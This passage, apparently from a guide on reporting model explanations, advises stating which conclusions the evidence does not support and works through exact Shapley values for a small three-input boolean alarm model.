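| Attributions from other accurate models, if the report draws conclusions about the world | The ranking may depend on the choice of model |

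Some entries will be "not tested", which is still useful to know. The report should also list the conclusions that the evidence doesn't support, especially if the readers are applicants or patients who can't run the model themselves.

The alarm model outputs 1 when A and B are both on or C is on. Its average output is 0.625 over all eight inputs, which are equally likely. For A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, it outputs 1, and the marginal Shapley values are 0.292 for A, 0.292 for B and −0.208 for C. These values are exact, and A and B are tied. Keeping A and B on guarantees an output of 1, and both are on in a quarter of all inputs. Turning off either A or B would change the output to 0, while turning on C would leave it at 1.
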